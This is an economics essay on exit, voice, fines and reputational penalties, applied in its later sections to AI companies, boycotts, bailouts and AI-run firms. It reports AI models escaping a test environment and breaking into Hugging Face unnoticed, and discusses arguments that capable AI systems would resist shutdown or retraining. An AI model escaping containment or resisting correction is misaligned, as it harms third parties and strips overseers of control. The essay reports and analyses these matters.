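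Yang found that in the more exposed areas, Wells Fargo charged home buyers significantly higher interest rates after the scandal, while online lenders and other banks did not. She suggests that the borrowers who remained were loyal customers who rarely compared offers. People refinancing a mortgage, who tend to shop around more, saw no such increase.

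## Complaint and regulation when customers cannot leave

Home buyers who stayed with Wells Fargo and paid higher rates could still complain to the bank, a regulator or a member of Congress. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Albert Hirschman asked when such complaints can fix a failing organization and when losing customers works better. He wrote mainly about firms, schools and public services that get worse through carelessness. His argument also applies to misconduct, because a complaint can expose it or lead to a lawsuit, which raises p or F in the inequality G > p(sV + F).

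### How exit can silence complaint

Exit works by reducing sales, which prompts managers to look for the cause. Hirschman thought this worked best when some customers are alert and others slow to react. Managers are warned when the alert customers leave, and revenue from the slower ones keeps the firm from going bankrupt before it can improve.

Customers can explain what is wrong when they complain, but they usually don't when they leave. Complaining takes time, though, and customers who kept quiet benefit equally if it succeeds. In a later article, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman decided he had underrated voice in some situations, partly because the effort can itself become a benefit, as when people enjoy joining a protest.

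Hirschman's theory grew out of his fieldwork in Nigeria for a study of the World Bank, as Public Books' *Listen Closely* describes. The state railway was losing peanut traffic to lorries, even though the peanuts travelled some 800 miles from the north to the ports, a distance over which trains should easily beat lorries. Yet the railway did not improve. Hirschman gave two reasons. The government covered the railway's losses, so managers could tolerate losing business. And the shippers who minded delays most, and would have complained the loudest, were the first to switch. Without lorries, he argued, they would have had to fight for a better railway.

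When a price rises, the customers who barely thought the product worth buying leave first. When quality falls, the customers who care most about it may leave first if there is a better but more expensive alternative. Suppose a state school gets worse and a private school costs $8,000 a year. A family that would pay $10,000 to avoid the decline moves its child, while one that would pay only $3,000 stays, so the state school loses the parents with the most reason to complain.

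Hirschman used the term "lazy monopoly" for an organization that would rather avoid trouble than maximize profit, and is therefore glad when its critics leave. One of his examples was an electricity company whose most exasperated customers move away or buy their own generators. Because those customers no longer press the company to improve, a little competition may leave the remaining customers worse off than no competition would.

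The idea of a lazy monopoly applies only if managers don't much mind losing revenue. PG&E doesn't fit this description, since it campaigned to keep cities from buying power elsewhere. The idea fits best where the state covers losses, as in Nigeria, or where so few customers can leave that the firm loses little revenue.

Hirschman used "loyalty" to mean an attachment that makes people stay for a while in the hope of improvement. It delays exit and gives voice time to work. But a loyal customer who might eventually leave has more influence than one who never would, so unlimited loyalty mostly protects the firm.

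### Complaints to American airlines

Hirschman did not settle whether market power leads to more complaints or fewer. Customers with few alternatives have more reason to complain, but the firm may have less reason to listen. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) proposes an answer and tests it on US airlines.

In their model, customers and the firm have an unwritten bargain. The customer complains about a lapse, the firm compensates her, and she stays. The firm will keep its side only if her future business is worth more than the compensation, and she will complain only if the compensation covers her trouble. Both conditions can hold when

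δm / (1 − δ(1 − q)) ≥ k

where m is the firm's margin on her in each period before any compensation, q the chance of a lapse, δ the weight the firm gives to the next period, and k what it costs her to complain. Let δ be 0.9 and q be 0.2. An airline with a margin of $20 can then afford compensation of up to $64, so a complaint that takes $10 worth of her time may be worthwhile. With a margin of $2 it can afford only about $6, and she has no reason to bother.

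Market power raises m, so the model predicts more complaints to dominant firms. The prediction may fail for a complete monopoly, because a customer who threatened to leave would soon come "crawling back".

To test this, the researchers bought all the tweets from August 2012 to July 2014 that mentioned one of the seven largest American airlines. Removing retweets and irrelevant messages left almost 3.9 million. About 36 per cent came from users whose profiles named a city with a major airport. For each airline, city and day, the researchers compared the number of these tweets with the number of flights that left more than 15 minutes late or were cancelled. They also compared airlines in the same city on the same day, so that a storm that delayed every airline would not distort the result.

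The table shows how much tweets increased when an airline's delays were one standard deviation worse than usual for it in that city.

| Airline's share of flights in the city | Increase in tweets, standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Under 15% | 0.063 |
| 15–30% | 0.076 |
| 30–50% | 0.117 |
| Over 50% | 0.154 |

Passengers thus responded more than twice as strongly to delays where one airline ran most of the flights. Very negative tweets and tweets about lateness increased the most. Dominance also made more difference when the delay was the airline's fault, so people were probably not tweeting just out of boredom. Still, delays explain only about half a per cent of the daily variation in tweets.

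Airlines publicly answered about 21 per cent of the tweets, and just over a third of those sent directly to their accounts. They were more likely to answer people from cities where they ran more than 30 per cent of the flights, and people who mentioned a frequent-flyer programme. The number of followers a user had made no consistent difference, except for the top 1 per cent. Gans and colleagues conclude that the airlines cared more about keeping valuable customers than about bad publicity. If so, a customer who brings in little profit can't expect much from complaining.

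An airline's reply to a complaint may be only an apology, though. Miller (2016), in *Exits, Tweets and Loyalty*, slides discussing the study, asked whether voice actually disciplines firms. The study did not test whether airlines became more punctual, and it could not observe which passengers left. Even the most dominant airlines had some competition, so the results may not apply to a household that depends on PG&E.

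Evidence from other services fits parts of the theory. Gans and colleagues report that Beard, Macher and Mayo (2015) found fewer complaints to the federal regulator from more competitive American telephone markets. On eBay, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that buyers with worse experiences were less likely to return, even though sellers' ratings were almost uniformly positive. Many dissatisfied buyers evidently left without complaining in public.

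Chile's school system provides a test of who leaves first. From 1981 the government paid private schools a subsidy for each pupil, which made it easier to leave state schools. The economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Miguel Urquiola compared places where private schooling grew quickly with places where it grew slowly. They found no improvement in average test scores, but the stronger pupils had moved to private schools. Hirschman would have expected this, although the study did not measure whether the remaining parents complained less.

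### Fines in place of lost customers

If neither exit nor complaint restrains a firm, the state can try to impose the penalty that customers do not. Von Meyerinck and colleagues found that customers stayed away less from sued companies that had few local competitors, so a fine that deters a restaurant chain may be too small to deter a company with market power.

A fine punishes a company without interrupting the supply to its customers. Scott Baker and Albert Choi, whose paper Public Citizen summarises, point out that reputational penalties can prevent trade that would have benefited both sides, while legal penalties cost money to litigate. If thousands of households left PG&E for diesel generators, they would punish the company at great expense to themselves.

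Whether customers end up paying a fine depends on its form and on whether the firm's prices are regulated. A monopolist with unregulated prices presumably already charges the most profitable price. A single fixed fine doesn't change that price, so shareholders bear the fine. A payment on every unit sold, as in the tobacco settlement, makes each sale more expensive for the firm, which then raises its price. At a regulated utility, customers pay the costs that the regulator lets the company recover, as with Californian wildfires.

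Courts can also help customers punish a firm themselves. Shapira (2016) argues in *Reputation Through Litigation* that the legal system influences behaviour partly by producing information about firms. The tobacco companies' internal files, for example, became public through lawsuits. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), he warns against cutting back litigation on the assumption that reputation will discipline firms instead, because reputation depends partly on the courts. Captive customers can do little with such information, but legislators and prosecutors can use it.

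### How a fine changes a firm's reputation

Iacobucci argues that a larger fine can increase or reduce the reputational penalty. For example, suppose obeying the law costs a sound firm 45 and an unsound one 75. A firm's later profit is 100 if customers think it is sound, 60 if they think it is unsound, and 80 if they can't tell. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

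| Expected fine | Who obeys | Later profit an offender gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither type | 20 |
| 30 | Sound firms only | 40 |
| 60 | Both types | 20 |

With no fine, obeying the law would cost a sound firm 45 and raise its later profit only from 80 to 100, so both sound and unsound firms break it. With an expected fine of 30, obeying saves a firm the fine and adds 40 in later profit. That total of 70 is enough to make a sound firm obey but not an unsound one, so customers can tell them apart. With an expected fine of 60, both types obey. Customers then learn little from a clean record, and breaking the law would reduce a firm's later profit only from 80 to 60. As the fine rises, the reputational penalty therefore goes from 20 to 40 and back to 20.

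Iacobucci concludes that a fine that reveals which firms are unsound may sometimes be better than one that deters as many offences as possible. If customers are completely captive, however, the firm's later profit is 100 whatever they think of it, so the reputational penalty is zero at every level of fine. This simplifies the regulator's calculation, but deterrence then depends entirely on the fine. The expected fine must reach 45 to make the sound firm obey and 75 to make the unsound one obey.

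### Why regulators hold back

Regulators may not want to impose fines that large. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation that serves their interests, because a company has far more at stake in a decision than any one customer does. In 2014 PG&E disclosed emails in which its executives had lobbied officials at the state utilities commission over which judge would hear a rate case. Michael Peevey, the commission's president at the time, had been president of Southern California Edison. PG&E dismissed three executives and later agreed to pay $97.5 million over improper contacts with the commission.

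Even an independent regulator has to worry that fining a financially weak company will interrupt a vital service. In May 2025 Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, fined Thames Water £122.7 million over sewage failures and dividends. Thames served about 16 million people, owed nearly £20 billion and was in danger of running out of money. That August, Ofwat let the company postpone most of the payment while it tried to restructure its debts. Some of its lenders also wanted leniency over future penalties as part of a rescue.

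### Alternatives to fines

A limit on growth, like the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo, works only if other suppliers can take the customers the firm turns away. If California stopped PG&E from growing, people in new houses would have no electricity. The FAA's limit on 737 production similarly hurt airlines that were waiting for aircraft.

Replacing a firm's managers lets its service continue. It also punishes the managers themselves, whereas a fine takes money from shareholders. But new managers who face the same incentives may eventually make the same choices. PG&E's new board did not prevent the Dixie Fire, although it had little time to repair a neglected network.

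Breaking up a company can give customers somewhere else to go. In 1984 the settlement of a federal monopoly case split the telephone company AT&T into a long-distance business and seven regional companies, which had to connect callers to AT&T's long-distance rivals on equal terms. Within ten years, AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent to about 55 per cent. But the regional companies kept their local monopolies. Breaking up PG&E by region would likewise leave each household with one set of wires, though regulators could compare the new companies with one another.

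Under public ownership customers still can't leave, so they depend heavily on officials listening to their complaints. Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River in April 2014. Residents complained about the colour and smell, but officials insisted the water was safe. That October, General Motors got permission to connect its local engine plant to another supply because the river water was corroding engine parts. The water was also dissolving lead from old pipes, but households stayed on it for another year.

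The city owned the water system, but a manager appointed by the governor ran the city, so residents could not vote the manager out. Losing General Motors as a customer did not lead officials to change the supply. As with the Nigerian peanut shippers, a demanding customer found an alternative while the others had to keep complaining.

### Investors and employees

A firm with captive customers still has to compete for money and staff, but it loses no money immediately when a shareholder sells, because somebody else buys the shares. A lower share price can hurt managers who own shares and make it more expensive to raise capital. But if customers will stay regardless, investors have little financial reason to object to profitable misconduct until they expect the state to punish it. PG&E's shareholders, for example, sold because of the company's liability for fires.

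Hirschman noted that shareholders are also less likely to complain when they can easily sell their shares. Investors who can't sell easily have more reason to complain. In 2017, Uber was not yet listed on a stock exchange, so its investors could not sell their shares on the market. That June, after months of scandals, five of its large investors demanded that its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resign, and he did. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so other shareholders can sell their shares but can't remove him.

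Employees with scarce skills may be better able to restrain a firm, since replacing them costs money even when customers cannot leave. Employees also know more about what the firm is doing, and Dyck and colleagues found that they expose many frauds. But if the most conscientious employees leave first, fewer people remain who would report misconduct. A resignation does more good when the employee publicly explains the reason for it. Hirschman was struck by how few senior American officials resigned in protest over the Vietnam War, and thought that many had persuaded themselves they could do more good by staying.

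## Have customers punished AI companies for scandals?

People who dislike an AI company's conduct can leave it more easily than most of the customers described so far. OpenAI's ChatGPT competes with Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and several other chatbots. Most have free versions, and switching doesn't cut users off from their friends. In early 2026 many Americans stopped using ChatGPT over a military contract, and its user numbers since then give a rough idea of how much such a protest hurts an AI company.

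### The boycott of ChatGPT

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let the military use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, puts the contract's value at up to $200 million. OpenAI said the Pentagon had accepted similar limits, but many users accused the company of opportunism. A campaign called QuitGPT urged users to cancel their subscriptions.

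Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates how many people use apps, measured the reaction. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) gives these figures for ChatGPT's app in the United States.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Uninstalls on 28 February, compared with the day before | +295% |
| Average daily uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March, compared with the previous 30 days | +200% |
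| Downloads on 28 February, compared with the day before | −13% |
| One-star reviews on 28 February, compared with the day before | +775% |
| Daily users on 1 March, compared with the previous week | −2% |

Uninstalls almost quadrupled in a day, but probably from a low level, since the number of people using the app hardly changed. Daily users did fall by 13 per cent on the Saturday, though part of that was probably the usual weekend lull. Removing the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and some who removed it may have kept using the website.

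Claude rose from 124th place in Apple's US App Store in late January to first on 28 February. *State of AI 2026*, a later Sensor Tower report (Huang, 2026), found that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT then regained the lead and still held it in June, by a smaller margin than before. ChatGPT uninstalls stayed high for longer, peaking in the week of 9 March at about three times their usual level.

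The campaign's figures are much larger, but they are not counts of cancellations. In early March it claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, including people who had only shared a message or registered on its website, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). Within days it was claiming 2.5 million.

### What the boycott cost OpenAI

ChatGPT was already losing market share before the boycott. Apptopia, another analytics firm, estimates in *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) that ChatGPT's share of daily users among the seven largest chatbot apps in the United States fell from 57 per cent in August 2025 to 42 per cent in February 2026. Gemini gained most of that share, helped by its place in Android phones and Google Search. Apptopia attributes Claude's rise mainly to a better product and advertising, because the app had been climbing since late January.

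ChatGPT's share kept falling after the boycott, but apparently no faster than before. *ChatGPT’s market share slips below 50% for first time* (2026) cites Sensor Tower's worldwide figures, which combine apps and websites. They show ChatGPT's share dropping below half in March and reaching 46.4 per cent by the end of May, when Gemini had 27.7 per cent and Claude 10.3 per cent. ChatGPT still passed a billion monthly users in May. Its share depends heavily on what is counted. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* reports a share of 76.85 per cent from Statcounter, which measures the visits that chatbots send to other websites.

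Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, calculated how much revenue OpenAI would lose in a much larger boycott. If 10 million people left and 5 per cent of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions, or $10 million a month. It was aiming for about $30 billion of revenue in 2026, or $2.5 billion a month, so the boycott would take away 0.4 per cent of its target revenue.

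OpenAI still made some concessions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. Within days the company amended the contract to state more clearly that the Pentagon could not deliberately use OpenAI's systems to spy on Americans. As in the advertisers' boycott of Facebook, leaving seems to have worked mainly as a way to complain. OpenAI also had to answer to its own staff, so customers may not have brought about the change alone.

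OpenAI had given in to complaints before. In August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many users found warmer. These users protested online, some threatened to cancel, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. This fits Gans and colleagues' finding that airlines were more likely to respond to their more valuable customers. But OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day.

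Anthropic also lost the US government as a customer in the Pentagon dispute because the company would not relax its limits. Drivers who want an old car to pass its emissions test likewise prefer a lenient garage. Customers who can easily leave push a company towards whatever they want, and some want fewer restrictions.

### Intrusions during tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that AI models had entered outside computer systems during tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff neither directed the intrusion nor noticed it for several days.

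Hugging Face was a third party, like the fishermen downstream of the electroplating company, because it was not harmed through anything it had bought from OpenAI. But AI customers have more reason to worry than buyers of plated metal, because a business that uses an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) often gives it access to files and accounts. If an agent from the same supplier has broken into someone else's system, the business has a self-interested reason to reconsider the supplier.

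Revenue gives little sign that many customers left. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 per cent to $10 billion in the third quarter, when the Hugging Face intrusion happened (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Anthropic's rose 47 per cent, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026). The two companies calculate revenue differently, so their growth rates are easier to compare than their totals. Anthropic had grown much faster in the second quarter, by more than 140 per cent, but few companies could sustain that rate.

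OpenAI's annualised revenue then stalled at about $50 billion. At the end of November it was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter mostly blamed a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. But that model launched on 17 November, according to Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, so it can't explain a weak October. Some businesses may have left over the intrusion once their contracts ended, although there is no direct evidence that they did.

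Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the incidents. Its initial public offering in November raised $81 billion, the most ever. The shares fell below their initial price but later traded 45 per cent above it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) notes that the company's prospectus had cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of the risks of AI. Before the sale, some investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, but *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) links the wider unease to debt and to doubts about returns on data centres.

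New shareholders who are dissatisfied with how Anthropic behaves can do little except sell their shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. The trust is meant to balance profit against the company's public mission, so it might restrain misconduct that shareholders would tolerate.

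By September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion.

### What fast growth can hide

A company whose market is growing quickly can lose many customers and still report record sales. OpenAI's revenue grew from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third. If it would have grown by 60 per cent without the intrusion, to $10.7 billion, then the reputational penalty was about $700 million in one quarter, and the published total would not reveal it.

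Anthropic's customer figures have the same problem. The number of customers that had brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. The customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The ninefold increase accounts for customers who left, but doesn't show how many did. If ten customers spent $10 each last year, their total spending would rise to $900 whether all ten stayed and spent $90 each or three left and the other seven spent about $129 each. Gross retention, which CrowdStrike publishes, would show the difference.

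A better test would compare each company with a similar one that had no scandal, as von Meyerinck and colleagues did with neighbouring shops. This is difficult because the most obvious companies to compare all had incidents over the summer.

Such incidents also make leaving less effective as a punishment. Suppose four AI companies each have 100 customers, and each loses 12 after an intrusion. If those who leave split evenly among the other three companies, every company gains 12. Forty-eight customers have switched, and no company has lost revenue. As in Iacobucci's model, customers also learn little about which supplier is more careful when all of them have committed the same offence. In February the companies had visibly made different choices, so people who objected to OpenAI's contract could switch to a competitor they preferred.

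Customers could still leave all four companies for an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Hugging Face said it detected the intrusion with a Chinese open-weight model after a closed model refused to help. But Perrigo notes that users can sometimes strip the safeguards from open models, and that nobody can recall the copies if a model proves dangerous. Switching would therefore reduce the four companies' sales but might not make anyone safer.

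### How closely customers are tied to one supplier

Businesses seem to switch AI suppliers less often than they switch models. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed technical managers in mid-2025 and found that 11 per cent of teams had switched suppliers in the previous year. Another 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23 per cent had changed nothing.

Market shares have nevertheless changed a lot. Alberto reports that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 40 per cent, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 per cent. These figures also come from Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, so they warrant some caution. Shares can change this much even when few customers switch, because most of the spending is new and companies can give it to whichever supplier they currently prefer. An AI company with a bad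 reputation may therefore keep most of its existing customers but win less new business, as Wells Fargo did at first.

No supplier has kept the best product for long. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026, recovered with new models and large price cuts, then disappointed users with GPT-6.2. Software developers spread their work across many suppliers when they are free to choose. On OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one account, twelve models were used more than any of OpenAI's in February 2026, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. The most used model came from MiniMax, a Chinese company. But people who choose OpenRouter probably want to be able to switch, so they aren't typical.

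Ordinary users are becoming freer to leave as well. About one in five now has more than one chatbot app installed, compared with one in twenty at the end of 2023. Several things still make leaving harder:

- A chatbot that remembers a user's job, family and preferences gives better answers than a new one would. Anthropic has reduced this cost for people arriving from its rivals by letting them import their saved memories into Claude.
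- A business that has built agents around one model has to rewrite instructions, reconnect its software and test everything again before using another.
- Large companies often promise a cloud provider a minimum amount of spending over several years, and can count AI models bought through that provider towards it. They can usually change to another model on the same cloud, but a supplier outside it costs them extra.

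Anthropic also charges mainly by use, so a business can reduce its spending without waiting for a contract to end. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Anthropic's managers would probably listen to any of them, as Boeing's board listened to airline executives.

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. Before OpenAI introduced advertisements in February 2026, it even saved some computing costs when a free user left. Its advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $3 billion on one busy shopping day in late November, though its finance chief, Sarah Friar, warned against reading too much into a single day. Advertising gives free users slightly more power, since OpenAI now loses some income when they leave. But it also gives OpenAI the same reason Facebook has to make its service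 a little worse for people who are unlikely to leave.

### Would the state rescue an AI company?

On 5 November 2025 Friar said in an interview that the federal government could provide a "backstop", meaning a guarantee, to help finance the chips for data centres. After an outcry she withdrew the word, and Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He added that if the company failed, others would carry on serving customers. Trump administration officials said the administration was not considering a rescue, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

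Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in a letter to Altman that he had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but not support for the whole industry (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Nine days before Friar's interview, OpenAI had asked the White House for grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including those that make electrical equipment for data centres. OpenAI had also committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its annualised revenue was about $20 billion. In an earlier letter to the White House, Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have to save it (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She offered no direct evidence of such a plan, and ordinary ambition could have produced the same commitments.

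People who deny that AI companies are too big to fail usually argue that customers could replace them. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that the country had at least five leading AI developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, adds that a technology company is mostly a group of talented people, who can take their skills elsewhere. ChatGPT users moved easily to Claude, which supports the view that customers could replace an AI company.

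But lenders might need a rescue even if customers did not. Daleep Singh, an economist and former White House official, described how losses could spread in Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*. If OpenAI faltered, other companies would lose their fear of being left behind and order fewer chips. Chips already serve as collateral for billions of dollars of loans, so as demand fell, the collateral would be worth less than lenders were owed. The companies also invest in one another. Horowitz writes in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that the International Monetary Fund counted 14 such deals since 2023, involving about $300 billion of share purchases and $650 billion of debt. Singh still doubted that the government would step in.

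If lenders expected a rescue, risky AI companies should be able to borrow cheaply, as large banks did. But CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI and others, can't borrow cheaply. It has about $50 billion of debt, and Horowitz cites a Reuters report from late 2026 that insuring $100 of this debt against default cost about $13 a year. If lenders would lose 40 to 60 per cent of their money in a default, that price implies a roughly 22 to 33 per cent chance each year that CoreWeave fails and nobody rescues its lenders. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of such insurance also charge for bearing the risk. Lenders might still expect more help for OpenAI, because more companies depend on it.

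By late 2026 many politicians wanted to rule out AI bailouts in advance. On 29 October Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution against emergency loans or new capital for insolvent AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar one in the Senate, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Horowitz, a conservative, also opposes bailouts. But the House resolution would not be binding, and Congress could change its mind in a financial crisis.

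The government has already intervened at one AI company without giving it money. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, resigned in November over a personal scandal that also raised national security questions. The board reinstated him after pressure from President Trump. Nvidia's market value had fallen by about $1.5 trillion in less than two weeks, and it regained nearly $1 trillion on the day he returned, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026). The former labour secretary Robert Reich said Huang and Nvidia had become too big to fail. The term applies only loosely, since Nvidia was not close to bankruptcy, but investors could reasonably conclude that the president cared about its share price.

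Governments can also help by reducing what companies owe to the people they harm. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* describes looser rules and legal protection as "covert" bailouts. One of its examples is a White House request on 12 November that federal agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. The administration presented the request as an update of ageing rules. If the new limits cover intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, they will reduce the legal cost of harming third parties.

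## Would AI-run organizations escape reputational discipline?

People still run every major AI company, and no large organization yet leaves most of its decisions to AI systems, but organizations have given these systems a good deal of work. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, American defence and security agencies have reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so without direction from staff. In a small experiment in 2025, Anthropic let Claude choose the stock and set the prices for a shop in its office, and the shop lost money.

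None of these cases involved an AI system deciding a large company's strategy or whether to admit a mistake, so there is no record of how clients treat an AI-run organization after a scandal. Any prediction has to rely on theory and on comparisons with firms run by people.

### Why an AI system might want to keep trading

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should care less about whether advanced AI systems share their values than about whether people and AI systems obey the same law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares living alongside very capable AI systems to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she looks for low prices and safety from theft, and doesn't much mind what her neighbours believe. His post *Seek Peace, Not Values* points out that people already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to live peacefully with strangers. Hanson is most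 hopeful if AI systems settle their own disputes under the same law that protects people, presumably because breaking it would then weaken their own protection.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) give a game-theoretic version of the argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Under today's law, an AI system is its developer's property, and the developer gains by switching off or retraining a system whose goals only partly match the developer's. A capable system would have reason to resist, and the developer would have reason to respond more forcefully. Each side then does best by disabling the other, even though both would prefer peace.

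Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. They have in mind ordinary bargains between humans and AIs, such as computing time in exchange for a cure for a disease. Each bargain leaves both sides slightly better off, and they can make another the next day. A contract not to attack each other would be worthless, because after an attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

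Suppose trade with people is worth 10 a year to an AI system that values each year's trade at 95 per cent of the previous year's. The present value of all its trade, starting this year, is 10/(1 − 0.95), or 200. Attacking its trading partners would benefit the system only if it gained more than 200 after costs. If people had so little to offer that the trade was worth 1 a year, the threshold would fall to 20.

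Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, said in a 2024 forum post with the same title as the paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, that an earlier version of the paper matched many of his thoughts. Guive Assadi discusses his related case for AI property rights in *48* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP. Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers.

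An AI system might also behave well to protect its reputation, without any new rights. Salib doubts this would be enough. In *44* (Filan, 2025), an earlier episode of the same podcast, he says reputation matters a lot in the economy but depends on law. At present an AI system has no recourse if a customer refuses to pay, and its developer could legally empty any account the system used. Trade without courts exists mostly in small communities where the same people deal with one another repeatedly. Salib also accepts that his argument fails for an AI system so powerful that it has nothing to fear from people.

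Even if the argument is right, it is mainly a reason to expect that an AI-run firm would not destroy its customers, and a much weaker reason to expect that it would not cheat them. In the example, the system loses its 200 only if misconduct ends the trade, and captive customers keep trading after being overcharged. Corporations have long had all three rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. PG&E had them and valued its future income, but still neglected its pipelines.

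### Institutions that no longer need people

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, starts from the idea that, at first glance, someone strong enough to take another's property will do so if it is worth more than the cost of taking it plus whatever the owner would have produced. Its author originally thought that law would protect people only while AI systems were about as weak as people, but became somewhat more hopeful.

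Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are less hopeful in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and their argument doesn't require AI systems to attack anyone. They think economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but more because these institutions can't function without people. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reason to educate people and give them some say.

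If AI systems did most of the work, this dependence would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues expect boycotts and strikes to lose force, because households would have a smaller share of the money and employers could replace strikers with AI. A harmful industry that struggles to recruit people could also use AI workers. Competition would push firms to rely more on AI, since a company that insisted on close human oversight might be slower and more expensive than its rivals.

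Household spending is now about 70 per cent of the American economy. Suppose a firm sells to everyone in proportion to their spending, and households responsible for a tenth of all household spending boycott it. The firm would lose 7 per cent of its sales. If household spending were only 10 per cent of the economy, the same boycott would cost it 1 per cent.

The argument also applies to the remedies that worked on Boeing and Wells Fargo. Regulators made those firms pay when customers did not, and regulators answer to governments that need voters and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Misconduct is profitable when G > p(sV + F). If they are right, the fine F could shrink along with s, leaving less to deter a firm.

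*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because millions of people who had lost their wages would still have votes for some time and might use them to slow the process. But a backlash would have to come before governments stopped depending on those voters.

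Salib and Goldstein dispute how soon people will have nothing to offer. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. If an AI system can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, it loses money by spending that hour on work that a person will do for $20. But software can be copied, and if running another copy costs $1 an hour, nobody will pay a person $20 for the same work. People would keep their bargaining power as long as scarce computing power made extra copies expensive, or some customers insisted on dealing with a person.

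### Three AI providers

How a particular AI-run provider would treat its clients depends on how easily they could leave, so neither argument settles it. Suppose three providers each have future profits V worth 1,000 and could each gain 50 from misconduct, with a probability of exposure p of 0.3 and a fine F of 20.

| Illustrative provider | s | Expected loss, p(sV + F) | Fine needed to deter a gain of 50 |
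|---|---|---|---|
| Easily replaced | 0.25 | 81 | None |
| Built into its clients' operations | 0.05 | 21 | About 117 |
| No substitute | 0 | 6 | About 167 |

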